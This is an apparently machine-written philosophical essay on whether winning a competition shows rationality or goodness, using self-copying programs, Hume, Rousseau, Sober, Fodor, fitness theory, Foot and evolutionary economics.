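# Does Winning a Competition Show That a System Is Rational or Good?

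## What the inference from winning to merit claims

Some writers hold that an organism, firm, culture, state or machine that outcompetes its rivals is for that reason rational, good or entitled to prevail. Defenders of conquest relied on this idea long before Darwin, and nineteenth-century writers on evolutionary ethics, who looked to evolution for moral guidance, put it in biological terms. It has returned in arguments about artificial intelligence. The British philosopher Nick Land, for example, claims that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete those with any other goal. People who accept or reject the idea do not always have the same inference in mind, so it helps to begin with a very simple case.

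### Two self-copying programs

Suppose that two computer programs, A and B, copy themselves. They start with equal numbers. In each round A's numbers grow by 5% and B's by 3%. After t rounds, A's share of all the copies is

s(t) = 1.05^t / (1.05^t + 1.03^t) = 1 / (1 + (1.03/1.05)^t)

After one round A holds 50.5% of the total, a lead that an observer could easily miss. Its share rises to about 87% after 100 rounds and about 98% after 200. The only difference between A and B described so far is that A's growth rate is two percentage points higher per round.

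The equation contains only the two growth rates. A might keep hospital records in order while B loses them, or the reverse. A might owe its 5% to efficient code, to overwriting other people's files, or to an administrator who likes its name. The curve would be the same in every case, so nobody can tell from the curve alone how A got its rate.

B has also grown in absolute terms, with about 19 copies after 100 rounds for every one at the start. A and B are not yet competing, because competition is a process in which systems contend for something scarce and success increases their later share or influence, and so far nothing in the example is scarce. Selection is already at work, since it is only the change in a population that results when some variants persist or multiply more than others. Competition begins if the computer has room for only 1,000 copies and deletes copies at random after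 each round until the rest fit. On average the shares follow much the same curve as before, but B now falls from 500 copies to about 130 after 100 rounds and about 20 after 200. The same code that flourished in the first version nearly dies out in the second because the computer has less room.

Self-improvement is different again. A system improves itself when it changes itself to do better by some measure, which has to be specified. Suppose again that there is room for everyone, and that after round 100 B rewrites its own code and starts growing by 7% a round. It draws level with A at about round 202 and leads thereafter. An observer who judged merit by the shares would have rated A higher for two hundred rounds and B higher after that. If B had instead rewritten itself to keep better hospital records while still growing by 3%, the improvement would not have affected the shares. Improving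 oneself and outcompeting others coincide only if improvement is measured by growth or happens to raise it.

### What "rational" and "good" might mean here

"Rational" has at least two relevant senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes coherence among a person's attitudes from responding to reasons. Instrumental rationality, which means choosing means that serve one's own ends, given one's beliefs, falls under coherence. A man is incoherent if he intends to buy groceries today, believes that he must get on his bicycle now to do so, and does not intend to get on it. We can tell this without judging whether he should buy groceries. Someone who stakes his life savings on a horse race may be coherent. If he is at fault, it is because there are strong reasons against the bet.

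In an example adapted from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that a cleaver is the most violent way. If she does not intend to use a cleaver, she is instrumentally irrational, but only because her attitudes clash, and she could also end the clash by giving up the plan. Darwall argued in 1983 that it does not follow from this kind of irrationality that she has any reason to do what her plan requires. Anyone who concludes that a system does what there is reason to do because it is very effective at getting what it is after makes the inference Darwall rejected. The inference is even weaker in this case, since effectiveness depends on resources and luck as well as on coherence.

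Philosophers disagree about how deep the distinction between coherence and responsiveness to reasons is. Some reserve the word "rational" for coherence alone, some hold that the two are ultimately the same, and Fogal and Worsnip's *Which Reasons?* defends a deep distinction. One case in this dispute bears directly on survival. Lois has some fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, yet she is not irrational if she eats it. Those who tie rationality to reasons usually reply that only the reasons available from a person's evidence should count. On either account, Lois may be rational and still become very ill, while a neighbour who refused the fish because of his horoscope stays healthy.

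Growth is part of neither conception, so we need not settle the dispute here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can judge whether a set of attitudes is coherent without knowing anything about the agent's situation, whereas what happened to program B depended entirely on its situation once memory ran short. The description of A and B also gave them no beliefs or intentions, so neither program, as described, has anything that could be coherent or incoherent.

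"Good" is even more ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) distinguishes being good as a member of a kind (a good knife, a good thief), being good for someone, and being good without qualification, as when one says that it is good that a friend came. When judging winners, it is useful to distinguish being good at something, good for someone and morally good. A good thief is good at stealing, but his skill is bad for householders and does not make him morally good. Ordinary speech often drops the qualification, usually without harm. *Three complications about attributive good*, a supplement to the same entry, gives the example of people who watch Sue at her dance recital and remark that she is good. They mean that she is a good dancer, which may be true even if she is not a good human being. Repeated outside that context, the remark can be misunderstood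 as praise of her character.

Program A is certainly good at copying itself, at least on this computer, but that doesn't show that its spread is good for anyone. Its spread might be good for A, in the way that Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, allows that rain is good for the crops and lubrication is good for the car. But what is good for a string of code may not count toward what is good overall, just as nobody thinks that what is good for a tan line does. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that wearing a certain outfit in the sun all day may be bad for your tan line.) Some philosophers, including Paul Ziff and Stephen Finlay, think that every use of "good" is relative to some end. On their view, "A is good" is incomplete until one names the end, and spreading is only one possible end.

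### Causes, justifications and Hume's gap

Someone who asks "Why is A everywhere?" may want to know what caused A's copies to fill the machine, which the growth rates explain. Or they may want to know what, if anything, justifies judging this a good result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) illustrates the difference with a man called Galahad, who sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and believes the pins will destroy them. An acquaintance persuaded him of this, hoping to make his hatred harmless. Galahad's hatred and belief fully explain why he sticks pins in the flag, but they don't justify it.

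The cause of something's spread can also help justify it. If a surgical technique spread because the patients who received it lived, their survival explains the spread and is also a reason to approve of the technique. But the spread itself doesn't provide that reason. If the technique had spread just as widely because it was quick to teach, that reason to approve of it would be gone.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the logical point at the end of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (1740), a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He remarks that writers on morality start with claims about what is or is not the case, then pass without notice to claims about what ought to be. He observes that an "ought" expresses a new relation, and that the writer owes an explanation of how it can follow from others "which are entirely different from it". Pigden,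 in *Hume on Is and Ought*, presents this as the claim that one cannot deduce an "ought" from an "is". Hume's wording is a little milder, since he asks for an explanation and says that it seems inconceivable that anyone could give one. The point does not depend on his further theory that vice and virtue lie in the feelings of the person who judges.

Applied to the programs, the gap is easy to see:

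Premise: A has outgrown B.

Conclusion: A ought to prevail.

This argument is not valid as it stands, but it becomes valid if we add the premise that whatever outgrows its rivals ought to prevail. That premise is itself an "ought" claim, so we could not learn whether to accept it by measuring A's growth for more rounds. Hume's point leaves open whether the premise is true, but it means that a defender of A has to argue for it directly.

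The same section of the *Treatise* contains an example of outcompeting. An oak or elm drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and destroys the parent tree. The tree caused the sapling to exist and the sapling caused the tree's death, and the same relations hold between a parent and the child who murders him. Yet nobody finds the sapling guilty. Hume used the case against philosophers who thought that morality consists in such relations. One might object that the murderer has a will and the sapling has none. Hume answers that the will is only a different cause of the same relations, but many people who think the will is what matters find this answer too quick. Either way, the sapling earns neither blame nor praise by outcompeting its parent.

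### Three readings of the inference

Hume's gap helps to separate three inferences that go under the same slogan, because each of them needs a different bridge across it.

On the definition reading, being rational or good means winning. A writer who holds that "better" means "more evolved" takes this view, which the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked in his 1903 criticism of evolutionary ethics. If the definition were correct, saying that A won would already be saying that A is good. This is nearly correct for some activities, such as chess, where being good mostly means regularly beating other players. It becomes controversial when someone extends it from "good at" to "morally good", or from winning to being rational.

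On the evidence reading, winning makes it more probable that a system is rational or good. For example, a traveller might choose a restaurant that has lasted thirty years over one that opened last week. Her standard for good cooking is separate from how long a restaurant lasts, but she believes that bad restaurants on that street tend to close sooner than good ones. If she learns that the old restaurant has survived because it pays no rent, she should reconsider. The inference therefore requires both an empirical belief about what makes systems win and an independent idea of what counts as good.

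On the authority reading, winning entitles a system to prevail, or leaves the losers no right to object. The right of conquest is the standard example. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau attributes a version of it to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, in which the victor in war has a right to kill the vanquished, who may give up their liberty in exchange for their lives, and so the victor comes to own them by right. The victor need not be wiser or kinder than the people he defeated, because the inference relies on a moral principle about what winners may do.

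An argument that refutes one of these readings may not affect the others. One clear case of a winner that is not good, such as a computer worm that spreads across the world and wrecks hospital systems, is enough to refute the claim that being good consists in winning. It does not refute the traveller, who claimed only that winners are good more often than losers. Proof that the surviving firms in a certain market are no better than the ones that failed would refute the evidence reading for that market. It would not refute a believer in the right of conquest, who never said that conquerors were better. Nor would showing that conquest gives no rights rule out that the winning general was the better general.

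Winning can also confer authority without showing merit. The winner of a fair election is entitled to the office because of the rules that made votes count, and hardly anyone infers that she must have been the wiser candidate. Rousseau considers this kind of case when he asks by what right a hundred people who want a master can vote on behalf of ten who do not. He answers that majority rule itself rests on an earlier agreement. The authority reading is interesting only where there was no such agreement and victory alone has to confer the authority.

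An argument can therefore shift from one reading of the inference to another partway through. A writer may defend the modest claim that long survival is some evidence of merit, and then conclude that the survivor's rivals have no ground for complaint. That conclusion needs a separate defence even if the modest claim is true. The meaning of "good" can shift in the same way. A's share of the machine is excellent evidence that A is good at copying itself, but so far no evidence that A's spread is good for anyone who uses the machine.

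### Rousseau on the right of the strongest

The most famous argument against the authority reading takes up barely a page of Rousseau, in the third chapter of Book I. His target is the doctrine that force creates right. He thinks that rulers have a motive to believe it, since no one is strong enough to be master for ever unless he can turn his strength into a right and his subjects' obedience into a duty. The argument can be set out as follows:

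Premise 1: Force is a physical power, and to yield to it is an act of necessity or, at most, of prudence.

Premise 2: If force creates right, then the right passes to whoever has the greater force.

Premise 3: In that case, anyone who can disobey with impunity may legitimately disobey.

Premise 4: A right that lasts only as long as the force behind it adds nothing to that force.

Conclusion: Force does not create right, and we are obliged to obey only legitimate powers.

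The first premise alone would not trouble someone who believes in the right of the strongest, because that person already holds that yielding is a duty as well as a necessity. So Rousseau grants the supposed right and works out its consequences. By the second premise, program A would have the right to the machine until about round 201, and B, having rewritten itself, would have it from then on, though neither had done anything to the other except grow. By the third, a successful rebel is always in the right and an unsuccessful one always in the wrong, so all that matters is becoming the strongest.

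The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. If force makes me obey, I don't need a duty to obey, and if I am not forced, then on this doctrine I have no duty. Rousseau thinks that "Obey the powers that be", if it means "yield to force", is sound but superfluous, because nobody will ever violate it. He imagines a brigand surprising him at the edge of a wood. He has to hand over his purse while the pistol points at him, but he doesn't think he would be bound in conscience to give it up if he could keep it, even though the pistol is also a power. To those who add that all power comes from God, he replies that sickness does too, and we still send for the doctor.

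Rousseau's remark about the precept is not quite accurate, because people do sometimes defy a stronger power and suffer for it. If they had a duty to submit, they acted wrongly as well as dangerously, but the believer in force has offered no reason to call them wrong. A cynic could also accept the whole argument and say that there is no such thing as right, only strength. Rousseau has not refuted that position. But the cynic has given up the authority reading, since he can only predict that the losers' objections will fail, and can no longer tell them that they have no standing to object.

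A defender's better reply to the second premise is that the right may come from the victory itself and outlast the victor's strength. The argument so far would not address such a right. Rousseau takes up this kind of claim in his next chapter, on slavery. He argues that once soldiers lay down their arms, they cease to be enemies and no one has a right to kill them, so a victor who spares them in exchange for their liberty is offering them lives he had no right to take. Even if he did have that right, sparing them for his own profit would be no favour, and they would owe him obedience only as far as he could compel it. The supposed bargain leaves the two sides still at war. This is a strong answer to the claim that conquest creates a right, but it addresses only what the victor claims to have given in return. A different account of how an old victory creates a lasting title would need its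 own examination.

Rousseau's argument also does not apply to the claim that winners should rule because winning reveals superior judgement. That claim relies on the evidence reading and adds a principle that the wise should govern. Rousseau does, however, give a reason to question the evidence. Aristotle had held that some people are born for slavery and others for dominion, and Rousseau answers that he "took the effect for the cause". People born in chains lose even the wish to escape, so their position produces the servility that seems to justify it. If Rousseau is right, someone who compares winners with losers after a contest may be measuring what losing does to people.

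## What selection explains about a winner

Rousseau accused Aristotle of mistaking an effect of slavery for its cause. It is just as easy to be wrong about why a winner won, because anything that survives a contest has many features, and most of them may have had nothing to do with its survival. Evolutionary biologists face this problem when they ask why a trait became common, and they have a useful distinction for it.

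### Sober's sieve

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober explained the distinction with a toy that sorts coloured balls by size. The toy contains a stack of disks, with smaller holes in each disk than in the one above. When someone shakes it, the large red balls stay at the top, the medium yellow ones settle in the middle and the small green ones fall to the bottom. Every ball at the bottom is both small and green, but only its size got it there, since a small red ball would have fallen just as far.

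According to Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. Selection of a trait requires only that its bearers do better on average, for whatever reason. In the case of the balls, there was selection of both green balls and small balls, but selection only for smallness. Similarly, hearts pump blood and also make thump-thump noises. If organisms with hearts displaced organisms without them, both traits spread equally far, but presumably only the pumping helped the organisms reproduce.

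The accompanying trait may even be harmful. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to pass to offspring together, so a harmful gene can spread because its neighbour is useful, which biologists call hitchhiking. A single gene can also have both a helpful and a harmful effect. A feature that all the winners share may therefore have held every one of them back, and someone who copies a successful firm's habits may be copying ones that hurt it.

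Selection by the sieve explains why the balls at the bottom are all small, but not why any particular ball is small. Sober argued that natural selection likewise can explain why a population consists of organisms with certain traits, but not why a particular organism has the traits it has. Bence Nanay has criticised this claim, and *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013) replies that his criticism does not address it. One reason to hesitate over Sober's claim is that organisms, unlike balls, have ancestors, and selection among the ancestors affects which combinations of traits can arise later. A contest without reproduction, such as a chess tournament, lacks this complication, so it can pick out a strong player but does not explain why she is strong.

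### Fodor's objection

In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor denies that natural selection can be *for* anything in this sense. He considers frogs that snap at flies. Suppose that, where the frogs live, all flies are small black things in the air, and vice versa. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black things will then catch the same meals and leave the same number of offspring. If snapping spreads, was it selected for catching flies or for catching small black things?

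With a human breeder there would be an answer. Fodor imagines Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price, because price is what she has in mind. If short-rooted zinnias sold better, she would keep those. Natural selection has nothing in mind. Sober sets out the argument roughly as follows:

Premise 1: If there is selection for one trait but not for another that always accompanies it, then certain counterfactuals are true. (These are claims about what would happen if the two traits came apart.)

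The second premise is that such counterfactuals can be true only if nature selects with intentions or there are laws about which traits are selected for.

Premise 3: Natural selection has no intentions.

Premise 4: There are no such laws.

Conclusion: There is never selection for one of the two traits and not the other.

Replies soon appeared in the *London Review of Books*, where Fodor had put the case to a wider public. Blackburn (2007), in *Letters*, points out that every vertebrate with eyes may weigh slightly more because of the proteins in its eyeballs. The advantage obviously comes from sensitivity to light and not from the weight, since otherwise flatfish might as well have eyes on their undersides. In a letter printed below Blackburn's, Tim Lewens suggests dyeing polar bears green. If they survived and bred as well as before, that would be evidence of selection for warm fur, with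 whiteness only a side effect. Sober proposes testing hearts in the same way, by stopping the pumping but leaving the noise, then muffling the noise but leaving the pumping, and comparing the results. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both.

Lewens admits that dyeing a bear green removes both its whiteness and its match with the snow, so his test cannot separate the two. He thinks this is harmless, because being white is how the bear matches the snow. Blackburn thinks that comparison with other animals can separate them. Mountain hares change colour with the seasons, which suggests that whiteness helps only where it provides camouflage.

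Fodor did not dispute that such experiments work. In replies added to the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), he and his co-author Piattelli-Palmarini call it preposterous to deny that there is a fact about which trait causes success, or that scientists can discover it. They object that natural selection, unlike scientists, can't run experiments. They argue that it can respond only to the correlation between traits and success, which is the same for both traits. They also object to Sober's definition. If "there was selection for pumping" just means that pumping caused reproductive success, then it is empty to say that there was selection for pumping because pumping caused reproductive success.

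Sober seems to have the stronger case. Nothing inside the sieve has to recognise that size matters and colour doesn't, because the small balls fit through the holes whatever their colour. For the same reason, natural selection doesn't have to run experiments. The definition doesn't make the explanation empty either, because what pumping did for earlier animals is a separate fact from how common hearts are today. On the missing laws, Sober (2008) replies in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that biologists have plenty of general models that describe when there is selection for a given trait. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini doubt that generalisations covering so many kinds of creature and environment could be laws, and the dispute over this point remains open.

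The two sides agree that a list of traits the survivors share, however long, does not show which of those traits caused them to survive. For judging winners, this point is more important than the ones they dispute.

### Is "survival of the fittest" empty?

Critics have long complained that Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" is a tautology. If the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that leave the most offspring, the phrase means only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. Biologists have sometimes defined fitness in much this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those most effective in leaving gametes (eggs or sperm) to the next generation.

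The most popular answer among philosophers is the propensity account, which Susan Mills and John Beatty defended in 1979 in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*. On their view, fitness is a disposition, like fragility, and a fragile glass may never break. Suppose identical twins are standing together when lightning kills one of them, and the other goes on to have five children. The survivor left more offspring but was no fitter, because the two had the same prospects until the lightning struck. On an early version of the account, x is fitter than y in an environment if x is more likely than not to leave more offspring than y there. "The fitter probably leave more offspring" then no longer merely restates the outcome, and the fitter organism may lose in any particular case.

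Putting this into mathematics was difficult. Suppose that each member of type C leaves three offspring every season, while each member of type D alternates between five and one. Both average three. After one season D leads by five to three, but after two it trails by five to nine, and after ten C has 59,049 descendants for every 3,125 of D's. So variation in the number of offspring can matter as well as the average. One prominent advocate, Robert Brandon, concluded that a general definition would have to leave a part to be specified differently for each case. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey later proposed defining fitness by long-run growth across all the lines of descent that an organism might have. By their definition, an organism certain to leave one offspring is fitter than one with an even chance of leaving none or two, because the second organism's line will almost certainly die out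 eventually.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the propensity account of fitness succeeds. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, argues that it can meet the objections if one specifies the environment, the population and the number of generations. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew hold instead that fitness, as population biologists use it, measures evolutionary change and does not cause it. If they are right, calling a trait fitter describes how its share of the population is likely to change, and something else must explain the change.

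The definition reading of "good" is open to the same charge of tautology, since it reduces "the winners were good" to "the winners won." A defender could avoid this by borrowing the propensity account and defining "good" as *tending* to win, but would then give up part of the original claim, because some actual winners, like the surviving twin, would be no better than the loser.

### How often the fitter type loses

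Luck plays a much larger part in selection than the word "fittest" suggests. Suppose a new mutation starts as a single copy and has a 1% advantage, so that each copy leaves an average of 1.01 copies in the next generation, while the alternatives leave one. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, as is usually assumed, the mutation has about a 36% chance of disappearing after one generation. If it survives, it is still rare and faces a similar risk in the next generation. It is reasonably safe only once it has become fairly common.

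Population geneticists have a standard approximation, due to Motoo Kimura, for the chance that such a mutation eventually becomes universal. In a simple population with room for N copies of the gene, where s is the advantage, the chance is

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

When N is large, the bottom of the fraction is very close to 1, and u is about 2s. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore becomes universal about 2% of the time and disappears about 98% of the time. The results for two population sizes are as follows:

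| Effect of the mutation | Chance of becoming universal, N = 50 | Chance of becoming universal, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% advantage | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| No effect | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% disadvantage | 1.2% | about 1 in 24 billion |

In the larger population, the advantage makes the mutation twenty times as likely to take over as one that has no effect. Most advantageous mutations are still lost, so a type that disappeared was not necessarily inferior. How reliably winning indicates fitness depends on the size of the population. If helpful and harmful mutations with effects of this size arise equally often, a winner in the large population is almost certainly not harmful, while in the small one more than a quarter of the winners from these two groups will be harmful.

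Even the modest claim that a winner was fitter needs some evidence besides the fact that it won, because it may have won by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two populations whose fitnesses biologists have estimated at 7 to 3, but which then leave equal numbers of offspring. The fitter population may have been unlucky, or the estimate may have been wrong. If the estimate came from earlier headcounts, those may also have been due to luck, and still earlier counts would raise the same question. Biologists can avoid this problem by studying how the organisms' traits help them deal with their surroundings, for example when they feed or avoid predators.

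### Fitter where, and than whom?

A trait that helps in one place may be useless in another. Resistance to the pesticide DDT helps an insect in a sprayed field but not where nobody sprays. As Sober uses the term, a trait's environment includes the weather, predators and parasites, and the organism's other traits. Whether a trait helps also depends on what rivals are doing, as the biologist R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio shows.

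Suppose a population of 80 males and 20 females produces 100 young. Each has one father and one mother, so the males average 1.25 offspring and the females average five. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, a parent who has daughters can expect four times as many grandchildren per child as a parent who has sons. Lines that produce daughters will therefore spread, but their advantage depends on few others doing the same. As they spread, females become more common, and the advantage shrinks until it disappears when the sexes are equal in number. If females become the majority, parents who have sons can expect more grandchildren.

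This is also why selection need not make a population fitter over time. Sober notes that fitter traits replace less fit ones, but the average number of offspring per parent generally can't keep rising, if only because food and space run out. In the earlier example of the full computer, program A's code stays the same, but each copy of A can expect to leave fewer surviving copies once A has taken over than when B still filled half the machine.

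Competitors can't always be ranked from strongest to weakest, even in one fixed environment. X can beat Y and Y can beat Z, yet Z can beat X. *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors* (Benjamin Kerr and colleagues, 2002) reports this pattern in three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin and is immune to it, another is sensitive to the toxin, and a third is resistant but doesn't make any. The toxin-maker kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin-maker, because making the toxin slows growth further.

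When the researchers grew the bacteria on undisturbed plates, where cells competed mainly with their neighbours, all three strains survived. In shaken flasks, where the cells mixed, the toxin-maker eliminated the sensitive strain and the resistant strain then displaced the toxin-maker. The resistant strain won because the toxin-maker had already removed the sensitive strain, which would have beaten it. Its win doesn't show that it was the most competitive of the three, because each strain beats one rival and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors.

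Biologists have no single agreed measure of winning. Counting offspring works well for most animals, but it is awkward for colonies, plants that spread by cloning, and communities of several species. Leigh Van Valen suggested measuring fitness by the control of energy, and Frédéric Bouchard suggests using a lineage's chance of persisting for a given time. A lineage that multiplies rapidly and then collapses might beat a slow, durable one on some of these measures and lose to it on others. Anyone who says that winning shows merit therefore has to specify which kind of winning, and over what period.

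### What a heart is for

The account of selection so far explains how traits spread but provides no standard for judging them. Sober's sieve does not provide one either. A cook sieving flour wants the small particles and a prospector panning for gold wants the large ones, so whether the green balls at the bottom count as successes depends on what the person holding the toy wants. Sober says that "the name of the game" is clear in natural selection because biologists are asking about survival and reproduction. That tells us what they are measuring, but it does not give anyone a reason to care about the result.

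According to a well-known argument, however, natural selection does create a kind of standard. We say that the heart is *for* pumping blood, and we call a heart defective if it can't pump, but not merely because it is unusually quiet. No designer intended hearts to pump, so this standard needs another source. Larry Wright proposed in *Functions* (1973) that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), tied this to evolutionary history. On this account, roughly, a trait's function is to do what earlier instances of it did that caused the trait to be selected.

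On the selected-effects account, a trait's function is the effect it was selected for. This depends on Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for. Hearts have thumped for as long as they have pumped, but only pumping helped, so only pumping is their function. A heart that has never pumped still has this function because of what its ancestors' hearts did, so it counts as malfunctioning. Millikan points out that most instances of a trait may never perform its function. Nearly every sperm cell fails to fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still the function of sperm.

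If this account is right, selection explains more than how many of each type there are, because it also defines what it means for a part to work well or badly. But harmful things can have functions in this sense too. A virus has surface proteins that let it enter human cells. Earlier viruses with such proteins multiplied because the proteins did this, so letting the virus enter cells is their function, and they may perform it perfectly. The patient has no reason to want them to, and a drug that blocks them is good precisely because it stops them from performing their function.

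Cancers are a harder case, because the selection happens inside a single body. When doctors treat a tumour, cells that can pump the drug out may survive and multiply, and their descendants pump it out too. The pumping then looks like a selected effect, even though it may kill the patient and therefore the tumour. A defender might reply that so brief a history is not enough to establish a function, but would then have to argue for how long a history must be. The virus would still be a problem for anyone who wanted to infer "worth having" from "performs its function". Neither example is a problem for Millikan and Neander, because they were explaining what functions are and did not claim that we should promote them. Their accounts describe what something is good at, much as we might describe the good thief as good at stealing.

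The account has also met objections as an account of function. Christopher Boorse challenged Wright's version with the case of a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying poisonous gas, but is knocked out by the gas before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, yet releasing gas is not its function. Millikan and Neander can answer that the hose has no ancestors whose breaks helped them reproduce. The case of William Harvey is harder to answer. He worked out in the seventeenth century that the heart circulates the blood, without knowing about natural selection. Neander replied that she was analysing what present-day biologists mean by "function", which may not be what Harvey meant.

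Donald Davidson's "Swampman" raises a further difficulty. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical duplicate of a living man. The duplicate's heart pumps blood, but it has no history of selection, so on this account pumping is not its function and it could never malfunction. Millikan accepts this consequence, but many people find it hard to believe.

If Fodor's frog swallows a small black pellet, it has made a mistake if the function of snapping is to catch flies, but not if the function is to catch small dark moving things. An experiment with pellets could show that frogs do well only when the dark things are edible. Someone who thinks the function is to catch flies would cite that result, but someone who thinks it is to catch small dark things would reply that catching them was how the frogs got fed. As with the white bear and the snow, experiments can rule out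 many candidates and still leave more than one description of what was selected for. The standard that selection supplies may therefore be somewhat vague, even for quite simple behaviour.

### Foot's natural goodness

Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) offers a standard that is also based on facts about living things but doesn't depend on their having won anything. Foot argues that we can evaluate an individual plant or animal by how its kind lives. An oak needs deep, sturdy roots, so an oak with shallow, feeble roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats its share of the kill without joining the hunt is defective too. Human beings can't live well together unless they can rely on one another's promises, so Foot thinks a person who breaks promises for convenience has a defect of the same general form, and she counts moral vices as natural defects of the will.

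Foot explicitly separates her standard from evolutionary history. Calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about a species' past, whereas she asks what part the trait plays in the lives of its present members. She could therefore say that Swampman's heart ought to pump, if he counts as a human being. Being numerous also doesn't make an animal better by her standard. If grey squirrels displace red ones from a wood, the remaining red squirrels may be perfectly good red squirrels.

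Many of Foot's judgements still give us no more guidance about what to want than judgements about functions do. By her reasoning, a tapeworm that grips the gut firmly is a good tapeworm. This would not surprise Foot, since she thinks that judgements about plants and animals do not depend on our interests. Whether her account can guide us therefore depends on the human case, where the judgements are supposed to give people reasons to act.

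Critics have questioned whether facts about how a species lives can determine which of its members are defective. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill cubs fathered by other males, and this seems to be part of how lions live. A male that spared the cubs would then be a defective lion. If similar cruelty turned out to be a regular part of human life, we would not conclude that kind people were defective. Foot can answer that human good is not just survival and reproduction, and she allows that a person may choose to remain childless without being defective. This answer is sensible, but it relies on a view about which human lives go well, and it is not clear that biology supplies that view.

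John McDowell's *Two Sorts of Naturalism* makes a related point with the example of a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf can accept that wolves need to cooperate in hunting and still ask why *it* should join the hunt, when it could rest and let the others bring down the prey. More natural history would not answer this question, because the wolf already accepts that wolves need to cooperate and is asking what it has reason to do.

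## Whether winners are rational

Economists have usually asked an easier question than the one McDowell's wolf raises. They ask whether competition selects firms and investors that behave as a good reasoner would, however they make their decisions. If it does, winning is evidence of instrumental rationality, even when the winner's ends are worthless.

### Firms that act as if they maximised profit

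Textbook models assume that a firm knows its costs and the demand for its product, and chooses the most profitable output. Many managers report that they instead add a customary mark-up to their costs or follow a rival's price. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists could keep the assumption anyway. An expert billiard player, he wrote, shoots as if he had solved the equations for the path of the ball, and he wouldn't be an expert unless he could somehow get much the same result. Friedman thought that firms were similar. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a 2017 journal issue, quotes his remark that the cause of a firm's behaviour may be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". He argued that a firm prospers and expands if it happens to behave as a well-informed profit maximiser would, and otherwise tends to lose money until it closes, so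 the surviving firms will look as if they maximise profit.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had claimed less. A firm survives by making positive profits, not maximum ones, so it only has to do better than its actual rivals, who may all be performing poorly. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where there will still be traffic after the other travellers run out of petrol. The travellers still moving were lucky, though they may look wise, and different travellers would keep moving if someone moved the petrol to another road.

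Long survival doesn't rule out luck either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost his lead. Alchian reports that a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand. (The chance that a pair is still playing after n tosses is roughly √(2/(πn)), which gives 78 pairs and 8.) In each pair still playing after ten years, one player has been ahead the whole time at a game that takes no skill. Before crediting a century-old firm with good judgement, we would need to know how many firms started alongside it and what risks they took.

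Friedman's "random chance" creates a further problem, which the economist Sidney Winter raised in the 1960s. Suppose a bakery sets its price each morning by rolling dice, and on Monday happens to pick the most profitable price. Monday's profits let it expand, but on Tuesday it rolls the dice again, so its growth hasn't made profitable pricing any more common. Selection can produce the result Friedman wanted only if firms keep doing whatever made them grow, as organisms keep their genes. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls building simple models of an evolving industry for the dissertation he finished in 1964. He found that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

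The conclusion holds under some conditions. Winter and Richard Nelson later modelled an industry in which prices are fixed, all firms have access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that the same type of firm is then always the fittest, and that firms that maximise profit come to dominate. But in a real industry, prices depend on which firms are in it. In a 2002 model, Blume and Easley let prices respond and found that only profit maximisers could persist once the industry settled down, but that it might never settle down, and inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones in the meantime. Collins notes in *Nelson and Winter’s An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* that poor rules may also survive because the industry's history favoured them or because no firm has found a better one.

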